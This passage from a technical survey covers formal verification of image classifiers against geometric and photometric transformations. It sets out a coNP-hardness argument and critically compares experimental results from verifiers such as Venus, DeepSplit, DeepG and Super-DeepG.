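- If the first digit is 3, F(x) = 4x − 3.
- If the first digit is 0 or 2, F(x) = 1.

Each application of F removes the leading digit if it is valid, while an invalid digit sends the result to 1, where it stays because F(1) = 1. After n applications, the result is 0 only for the 2^n valid codes of length n. For n = 2, these are 5/16, 7/16, 13/16 and 15/16. The input 7/16 goes to 3/4 and then to 0, whereas 0.6 goes to 1. Each valid code of length n branches into two of length n + 1, which gives the set its fractal structure. The same two-neuron-wide block, repeated n times, can therefore test for 2^n separate points.

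The ideal F jumps at 1/4 and 3/4, so a ReLU network cannot compute it. Bournez and colleagues replace each jump with a steep slope of width ε. This creates false zeros, but each lies within ε of a shorter valid code. For n = 2, one false zero lies just below 1/4, the code for a single 1. A filter changes this number to about 5/16, the code for two 1s, and the clause checks then test that assignment like any other.

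The network keeps up to four numbers at once: x, the flags, the gadget's result and a working value. At the end, it adds the gadget's result to the count of unsatisfied clauses. If the formula is satisfiable, the output is 0 for some x. Otherwise, the output is at least 1/2 for every x between 0 and 1, including the false zeros, provided ε is small enough.

### Robustness to brightness alone

The theorem in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* implies that verifying robustness to brightness changes alone is coNP-hard for deep networks, though the paper does not discuss brightness. Take an image with one black pixel of value 0, and let the transformation add an offset between 0 and 1, so that the new pixel value can be any number in that range. Let class A's score be the output of the 3-SAT network, and let class B's score be a constant 1/4.

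The original image must have the label A. At x = 0, the first base-4 digit is 0, so the gadget outputs 1. The number of unsatisfied clauses cannot be negative, so A's score is at least 1 and the classifier outputs A.

If the formula is satisfiable, some offset gives A a score of 0 and B wins by 1/4. If it is unsatisfiable, A scores at least 1/2 for every offset and wins by at least 1/4. The network is therefore robust exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, regardless of how ties are broken. Brightness also satisfies the conditions for membership in coNP, so the problem is coNP-complete.

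The problem remains hard for larger images and smaller domains. A network can use only one black pixel of a photograph, and if the offset reaches only 0.1, the network can multiply that pixel's value by 10 to restore the full range. The same difficulty arises with changes of contrast, because multiplying a white pixel of value 1 by a factor between 0 and 1 also produces every value in the range. The gadget's result at x = 1 is also 1, so the white pixel has the label A.

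The networks in this proof differ greatly from ordinary image classifiers in depth and weight precision. For a formula with 50 variables and 200 clauses, the network goes through 50 digits for each clause, which takes 10,000 steps of several layers each. The paper sets ε to 4^−(m² + m + 2mn + 2n + 2) for n variables and m clauses, which is 4^−60,302 here. Writing each corresponding weight exactly takes about 120,000 bits, whereas trained networks usually store each weight in 32 or fewer.

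The proof also requires the offset to vary continuously. If pixel values are whole numbers, there are only 511 offsets to try. Even the 32-bit floating-point format has only about a billion numbers between 0 and 1, far fewer than the 2^50 codes that 50 variables require. The theorem therefore rules out a method that is fast for every deep network in exact arithmetic, but it gives little reason to expect a brightness check on a trained classifier to be slow.

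### Why rotation needs a separate argument

The region bound relies on every neuron's sum being linear within a region. Changes of brightness and contrast preserve this property, but rotation with interpolation does not. To find the new value of a pixel at position (a, b) from the centre, the software looks up the point

(a cos θ + b sin θ, b cos θ − a sin θ)

in the old picture, where θ is the angle. Bilinear interpolation then multiplies the horizontal and vertical positions of that point together. A neuron that depends on the pixel may therefore switch on and off several times as the angle increases, and the algorithm that lists regions cannot use linear programs on the resulting curves.

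A similar count works for a single rotation angle θ. As long as each looked-up point stays between the same four pixels, every pixel value is a weighted sum of 1, cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ and sin 2θ. The sums in the network keep this form until a neuron switches. Unless it is zero everywhere, such a function has at most four zeros in a full turn, so a layer of n neurons cuts an interval into at most 4n + 1 parts instead of n + 1. A shallow network therefore has a polynomial number of intervals, but their end points are generally irrational, and the margin may be smallest inside an interval rather than at an end point.

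The hardness result, however, carries over directly to rotation. Suppose that rotating an image by up to five degrees changes one pixel continuously from 0.2 to 0.8. A network can ignore the other pixels, stretch the range from 0.3 to 0.7 to cover 0 to 1, and set lower values to 0 and higher values to 1. The original image then gives x = 0, which has the label A, and the rotation produces every x between 0 and 1. Proving robustness to rotation alone is therefore also coNP-hard for deep networks.

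## Timing experiments with complete search

The worst-case theorems do not determine how long a verifier takes on a particular trained network, so researchers measure the time. They choose a set of problems and a time limit, run the verifier, and count how many problems it finishes with either a proof or a counterexample.

### The Venus experiment of 2018

In 2018, Kouvaros and Lomuscio timed Venus, their MILP verifier, on a network that classified 93% of MNIST digits correctly. By their count, the network had 1,481 nodes, including 588 ReLU neurons in a single convolutional layer. They picked 100 digits that the network classified correctly and gave Venus 200 seconds for each combination of digit and parameter domain. They couldn't compare the times with another tool's because they knew of no other tool for the same problem.

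| Transformation and domain | Finished, of 100 | Mean time when finished | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of up to 1 pixel in each direction | 5 | 48 s | 0 |
| Up to 3 pixels | 63 | 15 s | 0 |
| Up to 5 pixels | 87 | 26 s | 0 |
| Up to 7 pixels | 90 | 22 s | 0 |
| Up to 9 pixels | 90 | 20 s | 0 |
| Brightness offset 0.01 to 0.03, contrast factor 0.99 to 1.01 | 100 | 1.1 s | 2 |
| Offset 0.01 to 0.05, factor 0.97 to 1.03 | 100 | 8.2 s | 2 |
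| Offset 0.01 to 0.07, factor 0.9 to 1.1 | 100 | 8.4 s | 2 |
| Offset 0.1 to 0.5, factor 0.7 to 1.3 | 100 | 10.1 s | 2 |
| Offset 0.1 to 0.7, factor 0.5 to 1.5 | 97 | 5.5 s | 0 |

The mean times leave out the runs that hit the limit. If each of those counts as 200 seconds, the mean for translation falls from 192 seconds on the smallest domain to 38 seconds on the largest.

Of 2,000 runs, including the tests of scaling, Venus finished 1,782. Of these, 1,740 ended with a counterexample and only 42 with a proof. The experiment therefore measures how quickly the solver, Gurobi, finds counterexamples and provides very little information about how long proofs take.

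Kouvaros and Lomuscio conclude that the network is brittle even under small changes. For one-pixel shifts, the evidence is five counterexamples, with no answer for the other 95 digits. The evidence for brightness and contrast looks much stronger, since 98 of the 100 digits failed on the smallest domain. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the changes in that domain are barely visible, and it is surprising that a network with 93% accuracy would fail so often. The perturbation layer may be partly responsible, because a MILP solution can combine a harmless brightness change with harmful changes of up to ρ to individual pixels.

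### Why a larger domain can finish sooner

Venus finished 5 digits when the shift was at most one pixel and 90 when it was at most nine. The larger domain may be easier to search because it contains every counterexample in the smaller one and usually some new ones, and the solver can stop at the first it finds. A digit may also be robust to shifts of one pixel, which the solver has to prove, but not to shifts of three pixels, in which case the solver only needs to find a counterexample. This would fit the results for translation, where every finished run found a counterexample.

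Kouvaros and Lomuscio give a different explanation. They think Gurobi probably has optimisations that it can apply only in some cases. They add that a wider range extends the linear program only slightly, so it does not generally increase computation time.

They tested neither explanation. One test would be to measure the shifts in the counterexamples that Venus found on the three-pixel domain. If most were shifts of two or three pixels, they lay outside the smaller domain, and the digits may well have been robust there. If most were shifts of at most one pixel, the smaller domain also contained them and the solver failed to find them in time, which would point to the solver's internal choices.

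The results for brightness and contrast are a problem for both accounts. The second domain contains the first, and Venus finished all 100 digits on both, with counterexamples for 98 each time, but the mean time rose from 1.1 to 8.2 seconds. Additional counterexamples evidently do not always make a search faster. A wider range also loosens the bounds and can make more neurons unstable, which may have had a larger effect here.

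The one-pixel domain contains only nine whole-pixel shifts. Without the perturbation layer, nine runs of the network would be enough to check each digit's robustness, and a solver that fixed the nine shift variables first would have no unknown pixel values left. The continuous pixel changes that the perturbation layer adds are therefore a likelier reason that 95 digits took more than 200 seconds than the number of shifts, which cannot explain it.

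### Contradictory results for scaling

For scaling, Kouvaros and Lomuscio used whole-number factors. Each domain starts at a factor of 2 and contains all the smaller ones.

| Factors | Shrinking: finished | Shrinking: robust | Enlarging: finished | Enlarging: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 97 | 0 | 94 | 4 |
| 2 to 5 | 96 | 0 | 90 | 7 |
| 2 to 7 | 95 | 0 | 97 | 2 |
| 2 to 9 | 96 | 7 | 96 | 7 |
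| 2 to 11 | 93 | 0 | 96 | 7 |

These numbers cannot all be right if every row covers the same 100 digits and the same property. When shrinking by factors of 2 to 7, 95 digits had counterexamples. Those counterexamples also lie in the domain from 2 to 9, so at most 5 digits could be robust there, but the table lists 7. The row for factors 2 to 3 lowers that maximum to 3. The results for enlarging conflict in a similar way, because 95 digits had counterexamples on the domain from 2 to 7, but the table lists 7 as robust on each of the two larger domains.

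A copying error could explain part of this conflict, since the entries for factors 2 to 9 are the same for shrinking and enlarging, including the mean time of 3 seconds. ρ may also have differed between runs. The conflict involves only a few digits in each row, so the general finding that the network fails almost everywhere still holds, but the individual counts of robust digits for scaling are unreliable.

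The scaling tests are also far more severe than a small change in camera distance. A factor of 11 shrinks a 28-pixel image to less than three pixels across. The published enlargement formula copies pixels from the top left corner of the image. At a factor of 7, it uses only a 4 by 4 block, which is blank for nearly every MNIST digit. For those digits the network receives a blank image, so it can be robust only on the ones whose class it assigns to a blank image.

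### Gains from dependency-based branching

The 2018 network was too fragile to show how well a verifier proves robustness. In 2021, Kouvaros and Lomuscio tested dependency-based branching in a new verifier, Venus2, using norm balls instead of transformations. Dependency-based branching splits on the neuron whose state fixes the states of the most other neurons. Their three MNIST networks had two, four and six layers of 256 ReLU neurons, and each verifier had 30 minutes per problem. The table compares Venus2 with the 2020 version of Venus by Botoeva and colleagues, which adds dependencies as constraints but lets Gurobi choose the splits.

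| Layers | Radius ε | Venus: solved, of 25 | Venus: mean time | Venus2: solved, of 25 | Venus2: mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 25 | 0.6 s | 25 | 0.3 s |
| 2 | 0.05 | 25 | 5.5 s | 25 | 2.8 s |
| 4 | 0.02 | 24 | 84 s | 25 | 4.3 s |
| 4 | 0.05 | 3 | 1,603 s | 25 | 383 s |
| 6 | 0.02 | 9 | 1,112 s | 25 | 121 s |
| 6 | 0.05 | 3 | 1,595 s | 25 | 606 s |

Unlike the 2018 times, these means count an unfinished run as 1,800 seconds. The 22 unfinished runs out of 25 contribute 1,584 seconds to the mean, so the true gap between the two verifiers could be much larger than the gap between their means.

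The benchmark also included 186 problems about ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Venus2 solved all 336 problems, taking 97 seconds on average. The runner-up, nnenum, solved 293, taking 237 seconds on average. But Venus2 was slower on easy problems. Both nnenum and another verifier, VeriNet, solved more of the MNIST problems within 100 seconds. Kouvaros and Lomuscio attribute this to the time Venus2 spends building dependency graphs and MILPs.

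Kouvaros and Lomuscio also ran Venus2 with neurons chosen randomly instead of by their dependencies. On the six-layer network at radius 0.05, the random version solved 18 problems in 1,105 seconds on average, compared with 25 in 606 seconds for the full version. On the four-layer network, the random version solved 23 instead of 25, and the mean time rose from 383 to 712 seconds. (The paper gives this slowdown as 48%, but the two times imply 86%.) Choosing neurons by their dependencies therefore helps, but most of the rise from 3 solved problems to 25 has other causes, since the random version solved 18 and 23.

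Running several subproblems in parallel only partly explains Venus2's performance, since it still solved 21 of the 25 problems on the six-layer network with a single thread. Venus2 also saves time by making several splits from one dependency graph. Building a new graph for every split made the choice of neurons more accurate, but the extra time outweighed the benefit, and Venus2 solved only 17 problems.

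### Fewer subproblems and shorter times

Running the same verifier on the same problems with and without one technique shows the effect of search size most directly. *DEEPSPLIT* includes such an experiment on the two-layer MNIST network, using 75 problems, each with a 30-minute limit. The full verifier estimates both a split's direct effect on the output bound and its indirect effect through later neurons.

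| Version | Solved, of 75 | Time | Mean number of branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| All techniques | 75 | 32 s | 8,643 |
| Looser encoding of the split constraints | 75 | 185 s | 82,966 |
| Direct effect only | 75 | 430 s | 174,040 |
| One of the two bounding methods removed | 72 | 5,568 s | 1,470,569 |

Ignoring the indirect effect multiplied the number of branches by 20 and the time by 14. With the looser encoding, the factors were about 10 and 6. The last row is less informative about time, because three unfinished runs at 1,800 seconds each would account for 5,400 of its 5,568 seconds. The network and images were the same throughout, so the longer times in the other rows come from how the verifier searched.

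Comparisons between different verifiers are harder to interpret. On the fully connected MNIST networks, *DEEPSPLIT* reports speed-ups of 90 times over VeriNet and 157 times over nnenum. On convolutional networks, the speed-ups fall to 12 and 7 times. Each speed-up compares two tools' total times on the same number of problems, but uses each tool's own fastest problems, so the two totals can cover different problems.

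The patent application *Verifying Neural Networks* tests the same splitting rule on MNIST networks of the same sizes, again with a 30-minute limit. It reports a roughly tenfold speed-up over Venus, VeriNet and Marabou, except on the two-layer network, where Venus was faster at proving robustness. On a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, the new verifier solved every problem that VeriNet solved and was about five times as fast. On ACAS Xu, with a two-hour limit, it was the only tool to verify every property and was 25 to 100 times as fast as the others.

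No independent party ran these comparisons, and a patent applicant benefits from showing that the invention beats earlier methods. The developers of Venus2 and DeepSplit also ran the rival tools themselves. Small decisions about how to run and score a rival can affect the outcome. In a separate test of dependency-based branching, the patent application counts crashes of the rival tool Neurify as timeouts. The *DEEPSPLIT* experiments used default settings for ERAN and left out the attack that ERAN had used to find counterexamples in the 2020 competition. Comparisons of a verifier with and without one of its own techniques don't depend on how a rival is run, although the developers ran those too.

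Clip-and-Verify saves time only when it reduces the number of subproblems by a larger factor than it increases the time spent on each. In a summary that Kaulen and colleagues reproduce, the α,β-CROWN team says that clipping can cut both the problem size and the total running time by more than half for Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a controlled system settles into a stable state. On nn4sys, complete clipping roughly halved the number of subproblems, but each took 3.8 times as long, so the whole run took longer.

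### Proving compared with refuting

The results in *DEEPSPLIT* for convolutional networks show that a verifier can be good at proving robustness but poor at refuting it:

| Verifier | Proved robust | Refuted |
|---|---|---|
| ERAN, complete mode | 251 | 3 |
| DeepSplit | 240 | 42 |
| VeriNet | 188 | 42 |

DeepSplit builds on VeriNet, and both search for real counterexamples by following the gradient from a point where the relaxation allows a change of decision. DeepSplit's better splits and tighter bounds produced 52 more proofs but no more refutations, probably because the gradient search already finds most counterexamples without much splitting. ERAN ran without its usual attack and found almost no counterexamples, although it proved more networks robust than either DeepSplit or VeriNet.

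Refutations should also benefit most from a good order of subproblems. According to the abstract of a 2025 talk at ECOOP, a programming conference, Oliva, a verifier that looks for promising subproblems first, was tested on 690 problems and was up to 25 times as fast as earlier methods on MNIST and up to 75 times as fast on CIFAR-10. The average speed-up could be much smaller, particularly if many of the networks were robust.

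A single count of solved problems does not distinguish proofs of robustness from counterexamples. A verifier can solve 95 of 100 problems because it finds counterexamples easily, then fail on nearly every problem once the network has been trained to be more robust. Predicting its performance on such a network requires separate counts and times for proofs and counterexamples.

### Separating the causes of a slow run

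The networks in the Venus2 experiment have 512, 1,024 and 1,536 ReLU neurons, and their mean times at radius 0.05 are 2.8, 383 and 606 seconds. The time grows steeply at first, but far more slowly than in the worst case, where it could double with every additional neuron. Network size may not be the only cause of the growth, because the three networks also have different weights and may be robust on different numbers of images. In 2022, *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* described branch and bound with fast, imprecise bounds as increasingly ineffective on larger and more challenging networks.

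The number of unstable ReLU neurons in a network is probably a better guide to how hard it is to verify than the total number. DeepSplit could solve problems on the CIFAR-10 network in the patent application, which has 109,632 ReLU neurons, 71 times as many as the largest MNIST network. The radii for CIFAR-10 were between 0.0005 and 0.005, at most a tenth of the 0.05 used for MNIST, and such small changes leave most neurons stable in a typical network.

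Changing the radius while keeping the network and images fixed comes closer to isolating the effect of domain size. On the four-layer network, raising ε from 0.02 to 0.05 increased Venus2's mean time from 4.3 to 383 seconds. Kouvaros and Lomuscio explain that at the smaller radius the bounds are often tight enough to solve the problem without splitting. But a larger ball also contains more counterexamples, which changes the mix of proofs and refutations. *DEEPSPLIT* added a radius of 0.03 to the same benchmark because it gave a more even balance of proofs and refutations. Reporting the number of unstable neurons for each problem, and comparing only problems with the same answer, would separate these effects.

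Tests on transformations with only a few parameters may also rank verifiers differently from the 2021 results. A norm ball around an MNIST digit has 784 inputs, while an ACAS Xu network has five. Venus2 had a lower mean time than nnenum on all the MNIST benchmarks, but nnenum was faster on ACAS Xu, at 1.8 seconds compared with 11.3. The patent application reports that splitting on the inputs is essential for networks with so few inputs, and a composite network for rotation or brightness has even fewer.

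## Experiments on rotation, scaling, shear and translation

The 2018 version of Venus did not handle rotation or shifts by a fraction of a pixel. Later verifiers handle both, and most of their tests concern rotation, scaling, translation and shear. Shear slides each row of the picture sideways in proportion to how high the row is in the picture.

### One pixel under a small rotation

Brightness and contrast changes are linear in their parameters. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) also clip every value to between 0 and 1. This clipping is nonlinear, but two extra ReLU neurons per pixel can express it exactly.

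Rotating a picture changes the point in the original from which the software reads each pixel's value. For example, a white picture might have a black horizontal line, one pixel thick, just below the centre row. When the picture turns by an angle θ, the software finds the new value of the pixel ten places to the right of the centre by reading the original at a point 10 cos θ to the right of the centre and 10 sin θ below it. Only the height of that point matters, because each row has a single colour. The pixel's value is 1 − 10 sin θ until the point reaches the black row and 10 sin θ − 1 after that. It falls from 1 (white) at zero degrees to 0.65 at two degrees and 0 (black) at 5.7 degrees, then rises to 0.74 at ten degrees. If the picture turns the other way, the pixel stays white.

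The sine makes the curve bend slightly, and the curve has kinks at 0 and 5.7 degrees, where the point crosses a row of pixel centres. In an ordinary picture the columns differ as well, so the formula multiplies a horizontal weight by a vertical one. Scaling by a factor λ divides both coordinates by λ, which also produces curves. A shear or a sideways translation alone gives straight pieces joined by kinks, but with a simultaneous horizontal and vertical shift, the formula again multiplies the two weights.

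### One interval per pixel

The simplest enclosure records only the lowest and highest value each pixel can take over a range of angles. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) used such intervals in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* for what they describe as the first proof of robustness to rotation with interpolation. Their verifier, DeepPoly, then propagates linear bounds through the network.

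For rotations between zero and five degrees, the value of the pixel in the example lies between 0.13 and 1. The pixel directly below it starts on the black line, and its value lies between 0 and 0.87. At every angle the two values add up to about 1, because one pixel moves onto the line as the other leaves it. The intervals don't capture this relationship, so they allow a picture in which both pixels are nearly black, although no angle in the range produces it.

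Splitting the range of angles reduces the problem. Singh and colleagues tested one MNIST picture of a 3 on a six-layer network with 610 hidden neurons. Each pixel could first change by up to 0.001, and the picture could then be rotated by any angle between −45 and 65 degrees. They divided this range into batches and ran the network verifier once per batch. To get tighter intervals for a batch, they could divide it into smaller parts, bound the pixels in each part, and take the smallest box that contained all the results.

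| Batches | Parts per batch | Time to bound pixels | Time to check network | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 s | 1.9 s | No |
| 1 | 10,000 | 22.2 s | 1.8 s | No |
| 220 | 1 | 1.2 s | 5 min 51 s | No |
| 220 | 300 | 2 min 29 s | 5 min 30 s | Yes |

The second attempt computed the range of each pixel quite precisely but still failed, because a box that contains all the rotated pictures also contains too many other pictures. The third attempt used boxes that each covered only half a degree, but it failed because the interval arithmetic on the rotation formula was too crude. The successful proof needed 66,000 parts for a single digit, and we can't infer much from one digit about how often the method would succeed.

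### Bounding one operation at a time

Linear bounds can reflect the fact that all the pixels depend on the same angle. One way to obtain them is to write the transformation as network layers that compute the sine and cosine, the coordinates, the distances to nearby pixels and the weighted sum. Mohapatra and colleagues did this in 2020 with a system called Semantify-NN. An existing verifier can then check the composite network.

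The verifier encloses each operation separately. Each enclosure is slightly too wide, and the next operation starts from that widened range. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) say in *Certified geometric robustness* that this often leads to loose bounds. They left Semantify-NN out of their experiments because earlier work had found it less precise than one competing method and slower than another.

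Balunovic and colleagues measured how much precision is lost in this way, using their own linear bounds for each addition and multiplication in a transformation. With these bounds, they proved robustness for 14% of images under translation by up to a quarter of a pixel, 23% under scaling by up to 4%, and 12% under shear by up to 10%. With interval bounds, they could not prove robustness for any of the images. When they bounded the whole transformation in one step, the figures rose to 90% for translation, 75% for scaling and 38% for shear.

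### How a sampled bound becomes sound

The one-step method is called DeepG. It treats each pixel's value as a function of the transformation parameters and fits one line below the curve and another above it. (With several parameters, the lines become planes.)

Balunovic and colleagues work through an example with one pixel of an MNIST digit rotated by up to 45 degrees. DeepG first computes the pixel's value at a few random angles. A linear program then finds the line that stays at or below all of these samples and is closest to them on average. For this pixel, the line is 1.07 − 0.9φ, where φ is the angle in radians.

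| Angle φ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Line | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

This line is not yet a sound bound. At φ = 0 it equals 1.07, but no pixel value can exceed 1. At 45 degrees (0.785 radians) it equals 0.36, while the pixel's value is about 0.30. A verifier that relied on this line could miss a counterexample near either end of the range.

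DeepG therefore computes an upper bound on how far the line can rise above the curve. If this excess is g at the middle of an interval of width w and changes by at most L per unit of angle, it is at most g + Lw/2 anywhere in the interval. DeepG calculates L by applying interval arithmetic to the derivative of the transformation. It keeps splitting the interval with the highest bound until that bound is within a chosen tolerance of an excess it has found. In the example, the search returns 0.08 with a tolerance of 0.02. Lowering the line by 0.08 + 0.02 gives 0.97 − 0.9φ, which lies below the curve at every angle.

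This argument still holds despite the kinks. The slope changes suddenly at a kink but is bounded on either side, and Batten and colleagues prove that the largest slope between kinks is a valid choice for L. L is far easier to bound for a pixel's value, which takes only a few operations to compute, than for the margin of a deep network.

DeepG usually needs only a few samples. In a test that combined rotation by up to two degrees with scaling by up to 5%, it proved 96.5% of cases with 100 samples and a tolerance of 0.01, computing the constraints in 1.2 seconds. With 10,000 samples and a tolerance of 0.00001, it proved 98.2%, but computing the constraints took 46.1 seconds. At coarse settings, the tolerance mattered more than the number of samples, since 100 samples with a tolerance of 0.1 proved only 54.8%.

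### What DeepG proved

Balunovic and colleagues picked 100 random test images for each experiment and discarded those the network already misclassified. The networks had 9,618 neurons for MNIST and for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and 45,216 for CIFAR-10. They checked the network with DeepPoly in every case, using either intervals or DeepG's lines as its input. They also tried 100 random transformations of each image to look for counterexamples.

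| Data | Transformations, each up to the stated size in both directions | Counterexample found | Proved with intervals | Proved with DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Rotation 30° | 0% | 7.1% | 87.8% |
| MNIST | Translation 2 pixels on each axis | 1.0% | 0% | 77.0% |
| MNIST | Scaling 5%, rotation 5°, contrast 5%, brightness 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 34.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Scaling 20% | 11.2% | 19.1% | 70.8% |
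| CIFAR-10 | Rotation 10° | 10.8% | 28.4% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation 2°, shear 2% | 5.6% | 0% | 54.2% |

For the CIFAR-10 rotations, all but 1.4% of the images were either proved robust or shown to have a counterexample. In the MNIST test with four parameters, 66% of the images were left undecided, although none of the random transformations was a counterexample. Many of those images may be robust but have bounds too loose to prove it.

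DeepG's lines also worked on a much larger CIFAR-10 network, a ResNet with 312,000 neurons. With them, the verifier proved robustness to rotations of up to two degrees for 91.1% of images, compared with 1.3% using intervals. Verification took an average of 528 seconds per image, while generating the lines took about 25. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, call the pixel bounds the main bottleneck of earlier geometric verifiers. Which step is the bottleneck depends on the network's size and how the verifier analyses it.

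### Two lines instead of one

In the image with the black line, the pixel's value traces a V between zero and ten degrees. A single linear lower bound that follows the left arm of the V reaches −0.74 at ten degrees, where the true value is 0.74. Using the higher of two lines at each angle gives a lower bound that fits the V much more closely.

Batten and colleagues compute bounds of this kind. They start with DeepG's single lines and split the range at the sample where the curve is farthest from the opposite line. They then fit a new line to the samples on each side, requiring each line to stay below the samples on both sides. Finally, they make the result sound with the same kind of correction that DeepG uses.

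The upper bound improves less in this example. The constraints must describe a convex set, which contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points, so the upper bound cannot dip into the V. At 5.7 degrees it is still about 0.85, although the pixel is black. Batten and colleagues find that two-piece bounds work best when the curve has a single sharp corner and lose some of their advantage when it has many.

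For their main test they passed the constraints to the 2020 version of Venus, which had 30 minutes for each of 50 MNIST digits. They did not split the parameter domain. These are the results on a convolutional network:

| Transformation and limit | Proved, one line | Proved, two lines | Mean time, one line | Mean time, two lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, 10° | 20% | 48% | 1,447 s | 1,044 s |
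| Shear, 0.2 | 18% | 50% | 1,548 s | 1,044 s |
| Scaling, 1.3 | 0% | 10% | 1,750 s | 1,663 s |
| Translation, 0.15 | 0% | 32% | 1,767 s | 1,397 s |

The paper's abstract claims the method resolves "up to 32% more verification cases", which matches the gain of 32 percentage points in proofs for shear and translation. On a small two-layer network, the gain never exceeded six points, and the extra constraints made Venus slower. For scaling, the mean time on that network rose from 1.1 to 51 seconds with no additional proofs.

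The counts of counterexamples are less trustworthy. For shear on the two-layer network, Venus settled all 50 digits with either kind of bound, proving 20% robust and refuting 80% with one line, and proving 26% and refuting 74% with two. If the digits were the same, at least three were refuted with one line but proved robust with two. Some of the counterexamples are probably images that the looser bounds allow but no shear can produce, although Batten and colleagues describe them as valid. Such results should count as inconclusive. The same doubt applies to a six-layer network, where using two lines instead of one raised the refutations for scaling from 24% to 78%.

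A second experiment compared the method with DeepG's published results, this time with split domains. On the CIFAR-10 test that combines rotation and shear, DeepG proved 54.2% of cases. Venus proved 65.0% with one line and 66.0% with two, so nearly all of the improvement came from the tighter network verifier. For MNIST rotations of up to 30 degrees, DeepG proved 87.8%, while Venus proved 90.8% with one line and 92.9% with two.

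### Super-DeepG

Cohen and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA want to verify networks that detect runways during landing. Their tool, Super-DeepG, uses single lines, as DeepG does, but computes them with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once.

The first formula replaces the linear program. The best line below a set of samples must touch at least one of them, because a line that touches none could be raised closer to all of them. Super-DeepG takes each sample in turn as the touching point, calculates the best slope directly, and keeps the line with the smallest average gap.

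The second change is to the correction. DeepG splits the range repeatedly, and where it splits next depends on the previous step, so the work is hard to do in parallel. Super-DeepG divides the range into N equal pieces at the start and evaluates all the midpoints together. If the range has width w, the correction must allow for a change of up to Lw/(2N) between a midpoint and the edge of its piece. In the MNIST rotation tests, L was at most 29 per radian. With N = 250, the allowance is 0.006 for a range of six degrees and 0.001 for one degree.

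The next table compares the two tools on 100 images per test, using the networks from the DeepG study. Here the percentages are out of all 100 images, including those the network misclassifies.

| Test | Size of each subproblem | DeepG: proved | DeepG: time per image | Super-DeepG: proved | Super-DeepG: time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation 30° | 6° | 86% | 48.4 s | 86% | 1.14 s |
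| MNIST, rotation 30° | 1° | 98% | 210.7 s | 98% | 0.40 s |
| CIFAR-10, rotation 10° | 1° | 65% | 2,389.7 s | 65% | 7.58 s |
| CIFAR-10, scaling 1% | 1% | 69% | 248.1 s | 75% | 0.83 s |
| MNIST, translation 1 pixel | 0.2 pixels | 98% | 460.9 s | 98% | 1.34 s |

The largest speed-up, in the second row, is a factor of 526. Part of it comes from the hardware, because DeepG ran on a CPU and Super-DeepG on a GPU. Cohen and colleagues also note that DeepG ran more slowly on their machine than in the original study. The experiment shows that the new formulas lose no proofs on these tests, but it doesn't show how much of the speed-up comes from the formulas rather than the GPU.

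Cohen and colleagues could not run the code from the 2024 study by Batten and colleagues, because it depends on a separate MILP verifier, so they used its published results for the MNIST rotations. With subproblems of six degrees, the 2024 method, using two lines and Venus, had proved 91 of 100 digits robust in 28.3 seconds each, while Super-DeepG proved 86 in 1.14 seconds each. With subproblems of one degree, Super-DeepG proved all 98 digits that the network classifies correctly, in 0.40 seconds each.

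### Tighter bounds or more subproblems

Anyone designing a geometric verifier has to choose between computing tighter bounds and solving more subproblems, as those results illustrate. Batten and colleagues prefer few subproblems with tight bounds because Venus solves a MILP for each, which can take minutes. Super-DeepG uses linear bound propagation, so an extra subproblem adds little time.

FGV (Fast Geometric Verifier), by Yang and colleagues, relies even more on splitting. It uses intervals for the pixels and every neuron. The coordinates and interpolation weights for a given range of angles depend only on image size, so FGV computes them once and reuses them for a batch of images. Yang and colleagues report that it is between 60 and 42,600 times as fast per image as earlier geometric verifiers, and they used it on complete test sets of 10,000 images.

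Cohen and colleagues compared FGV with Super-DeepG on a CIFAR-10 network that Yang's group had trained for FGV. For rotations of up to ten degrees, FGV proved 63.2% of images robust in 1.04 seconds each by cutting the range into 100,000 pieces. Super-DeepG proved 63.1% robust in 0.97 seconds each with 1,600 pieces. On the corresponding MNIST network, the two methods proved about the same share of images robust, but FGV took 0.002 seconds per image and Super-DeepG took 0.17.

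On CIFAR-10 networks without such training, FGV stopped improving long before it reached Super-DeepG's 65%:

| Tool | Size of each piece | Proved | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGV | 0.002° | 6% | 0.57 s |
| FGV | 0.0002° | 19% | 5.39 s |
| FGV | 0.00002° | 23% | 44.4 s |
| FGV | 0.000002° | 23% | 443 s |
| Super-DeepG | 1° | 65% | 1.90 s |

In exact arithmetic, the intervals converge to the network's true scores as the pieces shrink, so the share of images proved robust should keep rising towards the share that are robust. The last FGV run used ten million pieces per image, each so narrow that rounding error may exceed the change in angle. That could explain the plateau, though Cohen and colleagues do not investigate its cause. Cohen and colleagues describe these networks as having no geometric training, but Balunovic and colleagues did train them on transformed images, though without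 a verifier.

Combining transformations multiplies the number of pieces. If a second parameter's range had to be divided as finely as the rotation range for the first CIFAR-10 network, FGV would need ten billion pieces instead of 100,000, and Super-DeepG would need 2.6 million instead of 1,600. The midpoints inside each subproblem also multiply, from 250 for one parameter to 62,500 for two and 15.6 million for three. Looser bounds that are practical for a single angle can therefore become useless for a combination, as the interval results for rotation with shear suggest. Super-DeepG's published tests apply rotation, scaling, shear and translation separately, so the only combination they cover is horizontal with vertical shifts.

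### Searching the parameters of a large network

GeoRobust, the tool presented in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks*, searches for the combination of rotation, scaling and translation that gives the smallest margin. It does this by running the network on transformed images, without using pixel bounds. It needs no access to the weights, so it can handle any architecture.

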